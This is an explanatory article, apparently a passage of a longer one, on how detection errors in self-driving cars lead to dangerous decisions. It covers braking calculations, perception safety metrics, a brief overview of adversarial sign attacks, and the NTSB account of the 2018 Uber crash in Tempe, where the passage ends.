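# How object detection errors in self-driving cars become dangerous: missed obstacles, misread signs and deliberate deception

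## How a self-driving car turns what it detects into driving decisions

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. The software must first work out from sensor data what is on the road, including other vehicles, people, signs, traffic lights and debris. Object detection is the step that finds these things and gives each one a type and a position. A detection error occurs when the result does not match the real road. For example, the software may miss a stopped truck, mistake a patch of steam for an obstacle, or read a 25 mph sign as a 45 mph sign. The car then acts on the faulty result, which sometimes leads to a crash but very often has no consequences. The outcome depends largely on the steps between detection and braking.

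Suppose a car is coming down a city street. A delivery van has stopped in its lane, and at the corner beyond the van stands a stop sign. (Engineers call the car whose software is under discussion the *ego vehicle*, to tell it apart from the other cars in the scene.)

### From the sensors to the brakes

In the classical design, separate programs each do one job and pass the result on. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception software, lists these jobs as sensing, perception (which covers detection, tracking and prediction), planning and control.

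Self-driving cars usually sense their surroundings with some mix of cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records colour and fine detail, so it can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one. Lidar fires laser pulses and times the echoes to measure an object's distance and three-dimensional shape. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it measures speed directly and works through rain, fog and dust. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, describes roughly this division of work. For the company's fifth-generation cars, Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* gives a range of more than 500 metres for a camera identifying a stop sign and up to 300 metres for lidar, so for part of the approach only the camera can detect the sign. Not every car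 carries all three sensors. Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez's *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026).

Combining data from several sensors (*sensor fusion*) can resolve ambiguities in the data from a single sensor. Waymo's *How we’ve built the World’s Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) gives two examples from San Francisco. When a camera detects a stop sign reflected in a shop window, lidar measures the solid surfaces there and helps the car identify the sign as a reflection. When steam rises from a utility hole, radar helps the car determine that it can drive through the steam.

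The detector represents the van as a three-dimensional box with a position, size, heading and a type such as "vehicle". Assigning the type is called *classification*. Detectors normally give each box a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score too low. Tracking then links the boxes from one moment to the next, so that the van keeps a single identity and the software can estimate its speed. Prediction uses the track and the layout of the road to forecast where the van will be over the next several seconds, which may be the same place if the van has stopped.

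All of this goes to the *planner*, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed. The planner might have the car slow down and stay behind the van or steer around it, and it normally leaves some clearance in case the measurements are slightly off. A control program turns the chosen path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The cycle repeats with new sensor data many times before the car reaches the van.

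The stop sign does not move, so the planner has nothing to forecast and needs only the rule that the car must stop there. Many systems already have that rule before the camera detects the sign, because they carry a detailed map. Waymo (2020) describes maps that include lane lines, crosswalks, speed limits and stop signs, including the signs that face other drivers. A car on a side street with a stop sign should stop, and if it is approaching too fast to do so, the ego vehicle can react early. The map does not show the van or a stop sign that a road crew put up this morning, so the car depends on its sensors to detect them. It also compares sensor data with the map to detect changes to the road.

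### One network from camera to steering

Some newer systems replace most of this chain with a single neural network. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe this *end-to-end* design as a model that takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration. Developers first train it to copy recorded human driving, then reward it for safe behaviour in rare situations, many of them simulated. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software adopted this design in 2024 with version 12, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written driving code with a network.

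An end-to-end network can still drive into the van, but it may not produce a list of objects that would show the van was missed. Stratil and colleagues point out that end-to-end systems lack an explicit perception output, which makes them harder to explain and check.

The two designs overlap, though. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and notes that these systems keep considerable internal structure. Some turn images directly into driving actions, while others learn object detection as a side task, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026). Waymo's current design falls between the two. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), developers can train the whole model as one piece, but one part still produces a list of objects from the fused sensor data. Another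 part forecasts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. A separate program then checks each proposed path for likely collisions and breaches of traffic law. How much this check helps with a missed van depends on whether the program has any information about the van.

### The kinds of detection error

The same few detection errors appear in nearly all work on the subject, and each tends to lead to a different kind of wrong driving decision.

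| Error | Example | Wrong decision it tends to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object (false negative) | The van or the sign is there, and the system does not report it | No braking; driving through the stop sign |
| Phantom object (false positive) | Steam comes out as a solid obstacle | Needless braking or swerving |
| Misclassification | A cyclist comes out as a pedestrian, or a 25 mph sign as 45 mph | Wrong predicted path; wrong speed limit |
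| Wrong position | The van comes out several metres too far away | Braking too late |
| Wrong speed or heading | A slow car ahead comes out as a fast one | Wrong predicted path; closing in on the car ahead |
| Late detection | The box is right, but for where the van was half a second ago | Braking too late |

Placing an object too far away is generally more dangerous than placing it too close. Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) distinguish safe from unsafe misdetections in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*. If the detector places a van closer than it is, the car generally just stops early, but if it places the van farther away, the planner treats road the van occupies as clear. They therefore propose a metric that counts a detection as a failure when the nearest surface of the predicted box is more than half a metre beyond the object's real one, because they assume the planner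 leaves half a metre of clearance.

The longer an object is, the more an error in its estimated heading misplaces its ends. A 30-degree error moves the ends of the box around a bicycle by about half a metre, but moves the ends of the box around a 12-metre truck by about three metres. This can make a corner of the truck appear to be in the next lane when it isn't, or outside a lane that it actually occupies.

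Late detection is easy to overlook because the detector has, in a sense, made no mistake, but a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in half a second. Tanaka and colleagues tested the effect of delay in simulation by giving a planner the true positions of all objects, but late. The driving score fell as the delay grew. Mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, stayed at a perfect 100 because it compares each detected box with the correct box for the same image, regardless of when the box arrives.

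### Why one bad frame usually does nothing

A detector that needs 100 milliseconds per frame (one round of sensor data) can produce ten results a second. If the van drops out of one of them, the tracker normally carries it forward. Stratil and colleagues note that trackers widely use a *Kalman filter*, a method that alternates between predicting where an object should be and correcting the prediction with the next measurement. For a single distance, the correction is

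$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{pred}} + K\,(z - x_{\text{pred}})$$

where $x_{\text{pred}}$ is the predicted distance, $z$ is the measured one, and $K$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the measurement is more reliable than the prediction. With no measurement there is no correction, and the prediction stands.

The filter smooths out brief errors but not persistent ones. If $K$ is 0.3 and one frame places the stopped van four metres too far away, the estimate moves by 1.2 metres, and correct frames soon pull it back. If every frame makes the same error, the estimate is off by 3.9 metres after one second.

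Trackers also commonly wait until a new object has appeared in several frames before passing it on, so a phantom object caused by a single flash of glare may never reach the planner. If it does and the car brakes, the next plan can release the brakes. But if the detector keeps missing a van that the tracker was following, the van eventually drops out of the tracker's memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, put that memory at typically less than three seconds. Whether that is a long time depends on the car's speed and how hard it can brake.

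The rule about single frames does not always hold for signs. Wang and colleagues found that sign readers in cars on the market commonly store a sign's type and location once they detect it, and keep that record until the car has passed the spot, however long that takes. This helps with real stop signs, because one good detection on the approach can be enough, but one false detection can also be enough for the car to register a stop sign that does not exist.

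### Who is left to correct the error

If the error reaches the planner, a human may still catch it, depending on the car. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts vehicles into levels from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2 and 4 matter most here.

At Level 2, which SAE calls partial automation, the car steers and brakes while a human watches the road and takes over when necessary. These systems are also called driver assistance, though SAE reserves that term for Level 1, where the car either steers or controls its speed, but not both. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), UNECE's international rule for Level 2 systems, states that they may fail to recognise some conditions and that the driver remains responsible throughout. The car must check that the driver is paying attention, warn a driver who isn't, and stop if the warnings have no effect.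 Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system despite its name, so if it misses the van, the driver is supposed to brake.

A Level 4 car drives itself within set limits, such as certain streets or certain weather. No human has to be ready to take over, so the system has to avoid crashes on its own. If the car fails to detect the van, any correction has to come from another sensor, a later frame or a checking program.

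Level 3 lies between them, and people often misunderstand it. A human must take over when the system alerts them, for example after an equipment fault. But according to the safety blog Safe Autonomy (2021), nobody expects that human to spot objects that a working system has missed.

### Total failure, erroneous behaviour and safe fallback

A *total failure* is one that the car or its driver can notice, such as when a camera goes dark or a computer stops responding. The car can then go to a *safe fallback*, which is what it does when it cannot continue. It may hand control to the driver, pull over or simply stop. For cars without a driver, the usual term is a "minimal risk condition". UN bodies were still working out the details in 2026. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the new UN rules, would have automated cars aim to stop in a safe place whether or not a human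 is on board to take over. Another draft, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the end state as a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights.

*Erroneous behaviour* means that the car acts on wrong information about the road while all its parts keep running. The missed van is the standard example. Because nothing has broken, the fallback may not activate.

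The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes a similar distinction in computer security, between attacks that cause an "availability breakdown", where a system stops giving timely and reliable service, and those that cause an "integrity violation", where it keeps giving answers but the attacker has shaped them.

### Words for deliberate attacks

People can also cause detection errors on purpose. A *hiding attack* makes a real object or sign go undetected, and an *appearing attack* makes the system detect one that is not there. For traffic signs, Wang and colleagues treat small printed stickers on a real sign as the most practical way to hide it, and a printed poster of a whole sign as the most practical way to make one appear. NIST's term for both hiding and appearing attacks is *evasion attacks*, because they change only the software's input.

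How an attacker designs the pattern depends on what they know about the model. In a *white-box* attack, they have the full model, so they can calculate how each small change to the image would shift its output and adjust the pattern step by step until the model stops detecting the sign. A pattern for the street also has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. In a *black-box* attack, they know little or nothing about how the model works inside. They may be able to feed it many images and learn from its outputs. If they can't, they can design the pattern on another model and try it on the target, which is called *black-box transfer*. *Gray-box* attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker might know the model's general design but not the values it learned in training. Carmakers don't disclose the details of their sign-reading systems, so Wang and colleagues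 regard transfer as the most realistic way to attack a car on the market.

An attack's success can mean either *model-level success*, where an attacker's pattern fools the detector, or a *system-level effect*, where the whole car does something wrong, such as driving through a stop sign. Researchers count model-level success image by image.

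## Calculating when a missed or phantom object is dangerous

An error that hides an object for two seconds may have no effect, or it may make a crash unavoidable. This depends mostly on the car's speed and its distance from the object when the software detects it. School physics gives a good first estimate of the outcome.

### Braking for an object detected late

Suppose a car travels at speed $v$ towards a stationary object, and the detector first reports the object at distance $R$. The sensors, software and brakes need a short time $t$ to react, during which the car covers $vt$ without slowing. That leaves $R - vt$ for braking. A car that brakes at a steady rate $a$ stops within $v^2/(2a)$, so it just avoids the object if that distance equals $R - vt$. Solving for the braking rate gives

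$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(R - vt)}$$

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use a more general form of this formula. They assume a delay of 0.3 seconds for an automated car and cap braking at 10 m/s², roughly the most that tyres can deliver on a dry road. With the same delay, a car needs the following braking rates:

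| Distance at detection | At 10 m/s (36 km/h) | At 20 m/s (72 km/h) | At 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0.9 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² | 8.8 m/s² |
| 40 m | 1.4 m/s² | 5.9 m/s² | cannot stop |
| 26 m | 2.2 m/s² | 10 m/s² | cannot stop |

At 20 m/s, the car covers the 34 metres between the top and bottom rows in 1.7 seconds, so missing an object for that long turns firm braking into the hardest braking possible. At 10 m/s, a 1.7-second miss that begins at 60 metres only raises the braking needed from about 0.9 to 1.25 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice. A tracker can bridge a miss this long, but only if the detector had already found the object.

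A car that detects an object too late to stop will hit it, but braking still reduces the impact speed. A car at 20 m/s that detects a stopped van 20 metres away has 14 metres left for braking and hits the van at about 11 m/s (39 km/h).

The limit depends on road conditions. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s² of braking, a car at 20 m/s needs 46 metres to stop instead of 26. A longer delay before braking has a similar effect. Suppose the car has driver assistance, the software never detects the van, and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice this and brake. The car then travels 30 metres before it slows, so even on a dry road the driver must start reacting at least 50 metres from the van.

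If the object is moving, the closing speed replaces $v$. A car at 20 m/s that is 26 metres behind another doing 15 m/s needs to brake at only about 0.5 m/s² to match its speed. Missing a car in flowing traffic is therefore usually less urgent than missing a stopped one, until the car ahead brakes.

Engineers often use a simpler measure, *time to collision*, which is distance divided by closing speed, but it doesn't show how hard the car must brake. For a stationary object at a given time to collision, the braking needed rises in proportion to the car's speed. An object two seconds away requires 5.9 m/s² at 20 m/s but only about 1.5 m/s² at 5 m/s.

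The same reasoning can show in advance where a miss would matter. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, insert hypothetical objects into the detected scene and check whether the planner's action changes. They write the set of places where it does as

$$Z(S) = \{x : \pi(S \cup \{o_x\}) \neq \pi(S)\}$$

where $S$ is the scene as detected, $o_x$ is a hypothetical object with position and motion $x$, and $\pi$ is the planner. For a program that only controls braking, the result is a corridor along the car's path. The corridor changes with speed, gets shorter when the car is already slowing, and disappears when the car is braking hard, since another object could not make it choose a stronger action.

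Pham Cong and colleagues then ran a detector at high resolution only on this corridor and on the objects that justified the current action. Including a low-resolution pass over the whole image, this processed 22–27% as many pixels as a full high-resolution pass, and the planner chose the same action in about 98% of frames. Most of the image therefore had no bearing on whether to brake at that moment. But the comparison was with the full high-resolution detector, not the real road, so an object that both versions missed counted as agreement.

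### Why standard scores treat all misses alike

Standard detection scores have no place for any of this. They start from two ratios:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct detections, $FP$ the number of phantom objects and $FN$ the number of missed ones. Lowering the confidence required to report an object usually raises recall and lowers precision. *Average precision* summarises this trade-off in one number for each type of object, and mean average precision (mAP) averages that number over all types.

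A missed car adds one to $FN$ wherever it is. Kaul and colleagues compare a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane with a car 10 metres directly ahead on a collision course. Missing either lowers recall by the same amount. If both cars are stationary and the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, it doesn't need to brake for the car in the next lane but must brake at about 7 m/s² for the car ahead.

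mAP also doesn't reflect how dangerous a phantom object is. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) reports that a detector that always places a phantom directly in front of the car gets roughly the same mAP as one that always places it 30 metres behind.

### Scoring errors by the effort needed to avoid a collision

Kaul and colleagues turned the stopping calculation into three scores. They ran three detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public collections of recorded drives with the real objects marked. They counted a real object as missed if there was no detection within two metres of it, and a detection as a phantom if there was no real object within two metres of it.

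*Maximum Deceleration Rate* (MDR) applies to missed objects. For each frame of the miss, it takes the braking the car would need if it reacted to the object from that frame on, and then keeps the highest value:

$$\text{MDR} = \max_i a_i$$

The object may be speeding up or slowing down, so the calculation of each $a_i$ is a little longer than before. If the object has speed $v_o$ and acceleration $a_o$, the closing speed after the reaction delay is $\Delta v = v - v_o - a_o t$. Braking at rate $a$ removes this difference in a time $t_b = \Delta v/(a + a_o)$. The required $a$ is the one that brings the car level with the object just as their speeds match:

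$$v(t + t_b) - \tfrac{1}{2}a t_b^2 = R + v_o(t + t_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}a_o(t + t_b)^2$$

With $v_o$ and $a_o$ at zero, this becomes the stopping formula again.

In one recording from Argoverse 2, BEVFusion, a detector that combines lidar and camera data, missed a real vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane for about 16 seconds. The required braking peaked at 2.4 m/s² during the first five seconds, while the gap was closing, then fell to zero as both vehicles slowed and stopped.

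That result may understate the danger, because BEVFusion processed the recording afterwards and did not control the car. The car slowed down because the driver or driving system had responded to the traffic. A car that relied on BEVFusion might have kept going, and the braking needed would have kept rising. MDR measures how hard the situation was along the car's recorded path, which can be much safer than the path the error would have caused.

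*False Speed Reduction* (FSR) applies to phantoms. It multiplies how long the phantom lasts by the average braking it seems to require:

$$\text{FSR} = (N \times T_{\text{cycle}}) \times a_{\text{avg}}$$

$N$ is the number of frames and $T_{\text{cycle}}$ is the time between them. In a nuScenes recording, a phantom stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds. The braking required in response never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but FSR came to 7.2 m/s (26 km/h), most of the car's speed of about 8 m/s.

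FSR is in metres per second, but it is better read as a ranking of phantoms than as a measurement, because its value is not always a speed that a car could lose. The highest value on nuScenes was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h. This is partly because the recorded car never slows for the phantom, so the required braking keeps adding up. The averaging also inflates FSR, because frames in which the phantom requires no braking count towards its duration but not towards the average. If a phantom lasted ten seconds and required braking at 5 m/s² for only one of them, the formula would give 50 m/s, although braking at that rate for one second slows a car by only 5 m/s.

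The ranking is also open to question. In one scene, a phantom that required braking at 1.5 m/s² for 12 seconds got an FSR of 17.5 m/s, while one that required 6.4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds got 9.5 m/s. That order makes sense for wasted time and annoyance. But the main physical danger of a phantom is that someone hits the car from behind, and brief, hard braking can be worse in that respect. If both drivers brake equally hard from 20 m/s and the one behind reacts a second late, the gap shrinks by 20 metres. Many owners have reported phantom braking, which is most alarming in dense traffic, but FSR does not include the vehicle behind, so the same braking gets the same score there as on an empty road.

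*Lateral Evasion Acceleration* (LEA) covers steering. It is the sideways acceleration the car needs to clear the object in time:

$$\text{LEA} = \frac{2\,|\Delta y|}{(t_{\text{coll}} - t)^2}$$

Here $t_{\text{coll}}$ is the time until the predicted collision, and $\Delta y$ is how far sideways the car still has to move. For two cars 1.8 metres wide, one straight behind the other, with a half-metre margin, $\Delta y$ is 2.3 metres. At 20 m/s and 40 metres from a stopped car, taking the collision time as distance over speed, LEA is 1.6 m/s², whereas stopping requires 5.9 m/s². Steering is often easier than stopping at higher speeds, but it only works if there is free space next to the object, which LEA does not account for.

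Kaul and colleagues sort the results into four bands:

| Rating | MDR (missed objects) | FSR (phantoms) | LEA (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | below 2 m/s² | below 1 m/s | below 1 m/s² |
| Moderate | 2–4 m/s² | 1–2.5 m/s | 1–2 m/s² |
| Critical | 4–6 m/s² | 2.5–5 m/s | 2–4 m/s² |
| Imminent | above 6 m/s² | above 5 m/s | above 4 m/s² |

Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for criticality. These thresholds have some basis, such as what counts as comfortable or emergency braking, but other choices would give different percentages. The labels also cannot be compared across columns. In the table, the 16-second miss of a real vehicle is labelled "moderate" and the 19-second phantom "imminent", though few people would choose the miss over the phantom.

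These figures probably understate the share of harmless errors. Before scoring an error, the method checks whether the car and the object could collide within five seconds, given how much each might brake, accelerate or move sideways. This check ignores lanes, kerbs and maps, and it treated a collision as possible for 98% of the missed objects on nuScenes. About 90% of the missed cars that then scored as critical were not in the ego vehicle's path, and their median sideways distance was more than 20 metres. A stricter check, which moves each vehicle along one predicted path, cut the number of missed objects rated critical or imminent from 2,946 to 47. The original count is clearly far too high, though 47 may be too low because the stricter check can overlook collisions that a later manoeuvre would cause.

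The scores can rank systems differently from simple error counts. On nuScenes, the lidar detector CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than a rival system built on the tracker AB3DMOT (about 40,200 against 36,200), but its phantoms were shorter or milder, and its total FSR was a third lower. BEVFusion had fewer than a tenth as many phantoms as either, but it missed more real cars than both and had the highest total MDR. Part of this may come from the test settings, because all three systems used the same confidence threshold and a confidence score of 0.1 does not mean the same thing in each. Even so, a developer who looked only at phantom braking would pick BEVFusion, the worst of the three on missed cars.

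### Measuring the change in the planned path

A formula for braking leaves out much of what a planner does, such as choosing a gap or passing a parked van. Philion and colleagues therefore measure how much an error changes the plan itself. They trained a neural network on the recorded paths of cars in nuScenes. Given a map and a set of objects, the network estimates where the car will be over the next four seconds, as probabilities over a grid of 0.3-metre squares. They run it once with the real objects and once with the detected ones, and add up the differences:

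$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{real objects}) \,\|\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{detected objects})\big)$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another. PKL, short for planning KL-divergence, is zero for a perfect detector and close to zero when detection errors do not affect the planned path. Missing a fast, nearby vehicle raises PKL much more than missing a slow, distant one, even though the metric has no explicit rule for speed or distance.

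*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), a re-analysis of PKL, shows that the metric can change greatly when accuracy barely does. One detector was about equally accurate when the car stood still (mAP 0.49) and in the lowest speed band above that (0.51), but its PKL was ten times as high in the second case (1.35 against 0.13). A car that is standing still has little use for information about the objects around it.

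Philion and colleagues also asked crowd workers which of two sets of errors looked more dangerous. They used 75 scenes in which PKL disagreed with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a standard score that combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. This is weak evidence about safety, since the workers had no special training and some of their comments suggest that they misunderstood the task.

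A more basic objection is that the size of a change in plan doesn't always match its danger. In one example from *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023), a car makes a long detour around a traffic cone that does not exist, which only delays it. In a second example, an error shifts the path slightly, and the car hits a real cone. PKL would tend to give the first error the worse score.

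Li and Yang propose looking at the costs that the planner weighs. In their example, hitting a cone has a cost of 10 and an emergency stop has a cost of 5. A planner that minimises expected cost stops only if the estimated chance of a cone in its path is above 50%. An error that raises this estimate from 0 to 40% does not change the decision, but one that raises it from 45% to 55% causes an emergency stop. The size of an error in the detector's output is a poor guide to its effect, which depends on how close the planner was to choosing a different action. This approach needs a planner with explicit costs, which many end-to-end systems lack.

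Another limitation of PKL is that it assumes other road users do not react to the car during the four seconds. According to the re-analysis, the network also has no route to follow, so it may be unable to predict whether the car will turn left or right at an intersection, and an object that matters for one turn may not matter for the other.

Tanaka and colleagues' planning-aware average precision penalises boxes more than half a metre too far away and does not require running a planner. To test it, they moved objects within 20 metres of the car by 0.6 metres and let a simulated car drive on the result. Moving the objects closer gave a planning-aware score of 77 and raised the driving score slightly, from 0.928 without errors to 0.935. Moving them farther away gave a planning-aware score of 25 and lowered the driving score to 0.858. Ordinary mAP was 83 in both cases, so only the planning-aware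 score reflected which direction was dangerous. But it overstated the danger for objects beyond 20 metres, where moving them farther away again gave a score of 25 but barely changed the driving score (0.925). A fixed half-metre limit is too strict for objects that the car still has plenty of time to measure again.

The evidence that developers should drop the standard scores is mixed. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car and compared their scores with the number of collisions. Average precision with extra weight on nearby objects tracked collisions best, with a correlation of 0.955, where 1 would be perfect. Plain average precision reached 0.90, while two measures of how far the planned path shifted, both simpler than PKL, reached only 0.77 and 0.65.

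In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a lower figure for mAP, 0.70, from their earlier simulations. Their preferred score, which checks whether the predicted box fully covers the side of the object facing the car and is no farther away than the real one, reached 0.925. The two teams disagree about how good mAP is, but both found that a fairly simple geometric score did best.

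These correlations compare whole detectors. A detector that makes fewer errors overall will usually make fewer dangerous ones too, so a plain error count can rank detectors well. But the count cannot be used to judge whether a particular error on a particular road was harmless, because that depends on distance, speed and path.

### How bad the collision would be, and how often it could happen

The braking needed for a cyclist and for a delivery van can be the same, but the harm from hitting them is not. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, add this to the score. They start with accuracy scores for detection and tracking, $S_D$ and $S_T$, and reduce both if the system took too long to detect objects or missed one that the car could hit. The final score is a weighted average:

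$$S = w_D S_D + w_T S_T$$

The reduction for a missed object depends on the worst collision that could follow. The factor is 0.9 if the collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 if someone would probably die. In one street scene, a detector found five of nine objects and reported no phantoms, so its precision was 100% and its recall 56%. One of the missed objects was a cyclist in the danger zone, which brought the safety score to 0. (The team had raised the speeds in the recording so that a collision would occur.)

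The factors are a matter of judgement and lead to some odd results. An otherwise excellent system that keeps failing to detect an object it could hit, with a risk of serious injury, can score close to 0.5, which the metric's scale labels "good, low probability of minor injuries".

In *EPSM*, some of the same researchers (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) have since criticised the older score because several of its parts overlap and its test for which objects matter works poorly in critical situations. Their replacement multiplies how urgent it is to detect an object by how severe a collision would be, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It then gives the worst case 16 times the normal weight and the next worst four times. These weights, again chosen by the researchers, prevent many good detections from offsetting one terrible miss. The new score also considers lane detection, because missing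 a car in the next lane is worse if the system has misjudged where its own lane ends.

Even a severe error matters less if the situation in which it does harm is rare. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) account for how often such situations arise, using a statistical model of long-term driving. The simulated car moves between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is going faster than 15 m/s, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. The rates at which it changes state come from recordings of human driving. Whenever a hazard appears, the car has a small chance of briefly overlooking it.

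They then allowed this failure in only one kind of situation at a time, with the same probability in each. At high speed, it caused more serious accidents between intersections than at them. At low speed, intersections were worse. A likely reason for the high-speed result is that the car has more chances to fail between intersections. In the recordings, cars driving fast between intersections began braking for a hazard 2,870 times without leaving that kind of road or dropping below 15 m/s, while the equivalent change within an intersection occurred twice.

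If the car has a one-in-a-thousand chance of overlooking each hazard in every situation, the model gives a probability of about 0.1% for a serious accident in 9,100 hours of driving. That estimate is not very reliable, because nobody has measured how often an overlooked hazard ends in a crash, so Popov and colleagues tried a range of values for such rates. They also found that wrong decisions by the planner mattered more than missed hazards, but this result depends on the failure rates they assumed for each. The model's ranking of the situations is more reliable than its totals, at least for roads like those in the recordings.

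Exposure is also a problem for the other scores. The whole nuScenes dataset contains about five and a half hours of driving, in 20-second scenes, and Kaul and colleagues used only its validation portion. That is enough to show that most detection errors are harmless in ordinary traffic, but far too little to show how often the rare, dangerous ones occur.

### Signs have no distance to brake for

None of these calculations works for a misread speed limit. A sign is not an obstacle, so there is no gap $R$ and no collision to avoid. The scores for missed objects exclude signs and signals, and in Schreier and colleagues' simulations the car received the state of each traffic light directly from the simulator.

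For a missed stop sign, the formula can still give the braking needed to stop at the line. But failing to stop may be fatal if a truck is coming on the crossing road, and harmless if the road is empty. The danger therefore depends on cross traffic, which can't be inferred from the sign, and on whether the car detects that traffic in time.

A misread speed limit acts even less directly, by changing $v$ in every later calculation. If a car reads a 25 mph sign as 45 mph and speeds up, the shortest distance in which it can react and stop grows from about 10 metres to 26. If it then first detects a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, it can't stop in time, although it could have at 25 mph.

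## What crash investigations found about missed and misclassified obstacles

The stopping formula starts from the moment the software detects an object. On 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and gentle braking, at about 2 m/s², would have stopped the car in time. The car never braked for her, so the failure must have occurred after the first detection.

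Most of the public evidence on that crash comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates the causes of accidents without assigning blame. Its investigators use the companies' own recordings, so for a few crashes they can trace an error from the sensors to the brakes.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with changing labels

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, including a lidar unit on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Shortly before 10 p.m. the car was doing about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a place with no crosswalk.

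The timeline below follows NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The braking figures are estimates from the recorded speeds, using the stopping formula with a 0.3-second delay.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way | 1.9 m/s² |
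| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stays put | 2.1 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays put | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | 2.9 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying put and the left lane | 3.0 to 4.4 m/s² |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays put | 4.5 m/s² |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | 4.8 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays put, partly in the car's lane | 8.6 m/s² |
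| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 11 m/s² |

Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, so for more than four seconds after the first detection it could still have stopped in time without braking at full force.

The labels mattered because the software used them to predict movement. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement to the investigation, the software combined an object's past positions with a goal that depended on the object's type. The goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and did not count it as an obstacle unless it was already in the car's path.

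Each time the label changed, the software also stopped using the object's past positions, which an ordinary tracker uses to smooth over brief errors. The woman was walking steadily from left to right, but after every change except the last, the software predicted she would stay still. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software instead predicted she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, neither prediction put her in front of the car.

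At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her. Because it still predicted that she would stay put, it chose to pass to the right of her, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked.

A correct label would probably have been enough, but only if it had lasted. The software had a "pedestrian" type but no goal for pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk, so the label alone would not have led it to predict that she would cross. It could still have predicted this from her observed movement if it had labelled her a pedestrian continuously. A correct label in a single frame would have erased her movement history, just as the wrong ones did.

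The gap was fairly obvious. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing the road outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they saw this routinely.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's label changed and could predict that a pedestrian might cross the road at any point. When the company simulated the crash with the new version, the software identified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and braked in time. This supports the explanation, but the new version had different detection, prediction and braking, so the simulation can't show which change prevented the collision.

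### Tempe, 2018: one second without braking

Uber's software finally made a correct prediction 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car still did not brake. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not warn them that the delay had begun.

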